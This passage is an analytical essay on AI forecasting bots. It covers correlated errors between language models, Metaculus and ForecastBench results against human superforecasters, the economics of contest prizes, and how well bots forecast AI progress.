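If the three forecasts had been 62%, 60% and 58%, averaging them would have gained only 0.0003. Adding a weak bot to a strong team therefore improves the average only if the extra disagreement makes up for the bot's larger errors. Metaculus uses medians for yes/no questions, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the logic is similar. In the spring, 62 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own test bots, which used essentially the same prompt with different language models. Many weak bots making similar mistakes probably pulled the median away from the few good ones.

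*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula for related questions, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

That calculation probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error depends partly on the same outcome. If two people entered unrelated random probabilities between 20% and 80%, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.89. The models were also older and had no web search.

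*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested averaging directly, using seven language models' forecasts for the 104 matches of the football World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the typical model.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from each, on 113 questions from a bot tournament. The best mix used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 Baseline points because its forecasts were unusual. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. They chose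 and scored the best mix on the same questions, so the exact gains are unreliable.

### Bots in open contests and on ForecastBench

In the open Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 22 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests, although he works with Preseen and so has an interest in bots doing well.

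Ranks in these contests can be misleading because so many entrants hardly take part. A bot that answers every question can outrank hundreds of people without being especially accurate. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that software generates from data series, such as share prices, and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In an earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

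In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up already. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute used "parity" to mean that the difference between a system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41 for Cassi), which doesn't prove that they are equally good. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

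Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas its own superforecasters work in teams. The company has a financial interest in this argument because it sells their forecasts, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its point about teams. The company also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench did worse than the market prices they were given, and that none demonstrably did better. A tie on questions that come with market prices is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can improve on those prices.

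### What happens to the prizes

Entering a bot is cheap. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, the 15 most successful prizewinners reported spending about $1.40 per question on computing, and the less successful half of the winners reported about $0.50. At $1.40 per question, a season of 300 to 500 questions costs $420 to $700. AI companies donate credits that cover some of this. A person who spent half an hour on each of 300 questions would need 150 hours.

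Spending more time on a bot didn't reliably bring better results. The top ten bots took anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, and the correlation between development time and score was only 0.08. A good model and reliable software seem to matter more. Metaculus' *FutureEval* mentions a developer who lost roughly $500 in prize money because of one bug.

Metaculus doesn't let bots win prizes in the Cup. On the 20 August leaderboard that de Neufville shows, bots were first, fourth and fifth. If they had been eligible, they would have received about 59% of the top five's prize money under the squared rule. This figure is calculated from provisional scores, but it suggests that opening the prizes to bots would leave much less for people, who already earn very little per hour.

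Even if a contest excludes bots, people can run one privately and enter its forecasts by hand. Checking a winner's identity doesn't reveal this, and several successful bots are open source. If many people did it, a crowd of hundreds could end up repeating the forecasts of a few language models. Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than its general movement towards the right answers would explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the models were much less accurate than the crowd, so good forecasters had little reason to copy them, though they have more reason now.

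Similar bots also make the prizes depend more on luck. If 20 developers use the same model and it forecasts a group of related questions badly, all 20 will fall behind, and a worse bot that uses a different model may win.

Sponsors may now find it cheaper to buy forecasts than to run a contest. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that AI companies now offer forecasts of similar quality. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, publishes forecasts and explanations from the suppliers Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. Suppliers' prices must also cover development and profit, but they could charge many times the $1.40 computing cost and still be cheaper than a $50,000 prize pool, which works out at $100 to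 $167 per question.

A sponsor who only buys forecasts needs to know which supplier to trust. Suppliers can test their systems on questions that have already resolved, but a language model may have seen the answers in its training data or in search results. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to ignore what they knew still showed a 52% gap in Brier scores compared with models that really didn't know. Contests on unresolved questions avoid this problem.

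Sponsors may therefore get the most for their money by running small contests to choose suppliers, then buying forecasts from several that use different models. Five MiniBench contests would cost $5,000 in prizes and provide about 300 questions, roughly the number needed to detect a steady ten-point difference in accuracy. This suggestion is an inference from the costs, and nobody seems to have tested it. A supplier's results on automatically written questions may also be a poor guide to how well it would answer the sponsor's own.

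### Are bots as good at forecasting AI?

Metaculus reports its comparison of bots and Pros by type of question, not by subject. In the spring, the bots were 3.5 points ahead on 21 numeric questions but 2.5 behind on 63 yes/no questions and 5.0 behind on nine multiple-choice ones. These samples are too small to rely on, but the bots' lead on numeric questions could be encouraging for forecasts of AI progress, since many questions about AI benchmarks are numeric.

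*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to a comparison by subject. It tested language models on four-choice questions about scientific results. GPT-5.4 got 81.7% right on AI research, slightly below its average of 83.4% across fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on AI than its average, while several weaker models did much worse. Predicting the results of particular studies is a different task from predicting how fast AI will improve.

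Alexander thinks the bots' success doesn't extend to questions about AI. He writes that in summer 2026, top human forecasters and AI systems both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI then solved one, which gives that forecast a Brier penalty of 0.90. He adds that some experts don't think AI questions pose a special problem, and one miss can't settle the question.

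Part of the difficulty may come from the bots' instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This habit could make a bot too cautious about a fast-rising benchmark, as with superforecasters used to slow change. Metaculus could check this by running the same bots on questions about AI with and without that sentence.

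In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, held in autumn 2026, entrants submit code that predicts whether a given AI system answered a given benchmark question correctly. The organisers already have the results but have never released them, so they can score entries without waiting for events to happen. They calculate a separate Brier score for each AI system. The code runs on a platform that blocks web browsing, which enforces the ban on human help more strictly than Metaculus can. The listed rewards are a conference presentation and authorship of a paper, not cash, and the top ten teams must publish their code.

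The organisers score each entry after it has seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of a system's graded answers. In Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, one team describes asking Claude to estimate a system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. Their program moves this estimate a quarter of the way towards 50% and then treats it as if it were four graded answers. If Claude estimates 90%, for example, the program starts at 80%. If the system then gets four of its first seven answers right, the prediction becomes

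(4 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ (7 + 4) = 65%

The full program also adjusts for how hard each question seems and how other systems answered.

In trial runs of the contest, this approach scored 0.199 before seeing any answers, compared with 0.25 for guessing 50% every time. Three leading language models also picked the better of two systems on a benchmark 77% to 80% of the time, while always choosing the newer system worked 64% of the time. But these systems and benchmarks were older than Claude's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

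On eight newer benchmarks, Claude ranked the systems only two percentage points better than sorting them by release date did, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead was eight points for new systems in general, but a simple statistical formula based on their names, makers and release dates did almost as well as Claude. Much of Claude's success on older systems may therefore come from knowing how good they are, which is little help in forecasting systems that don't exist yet.
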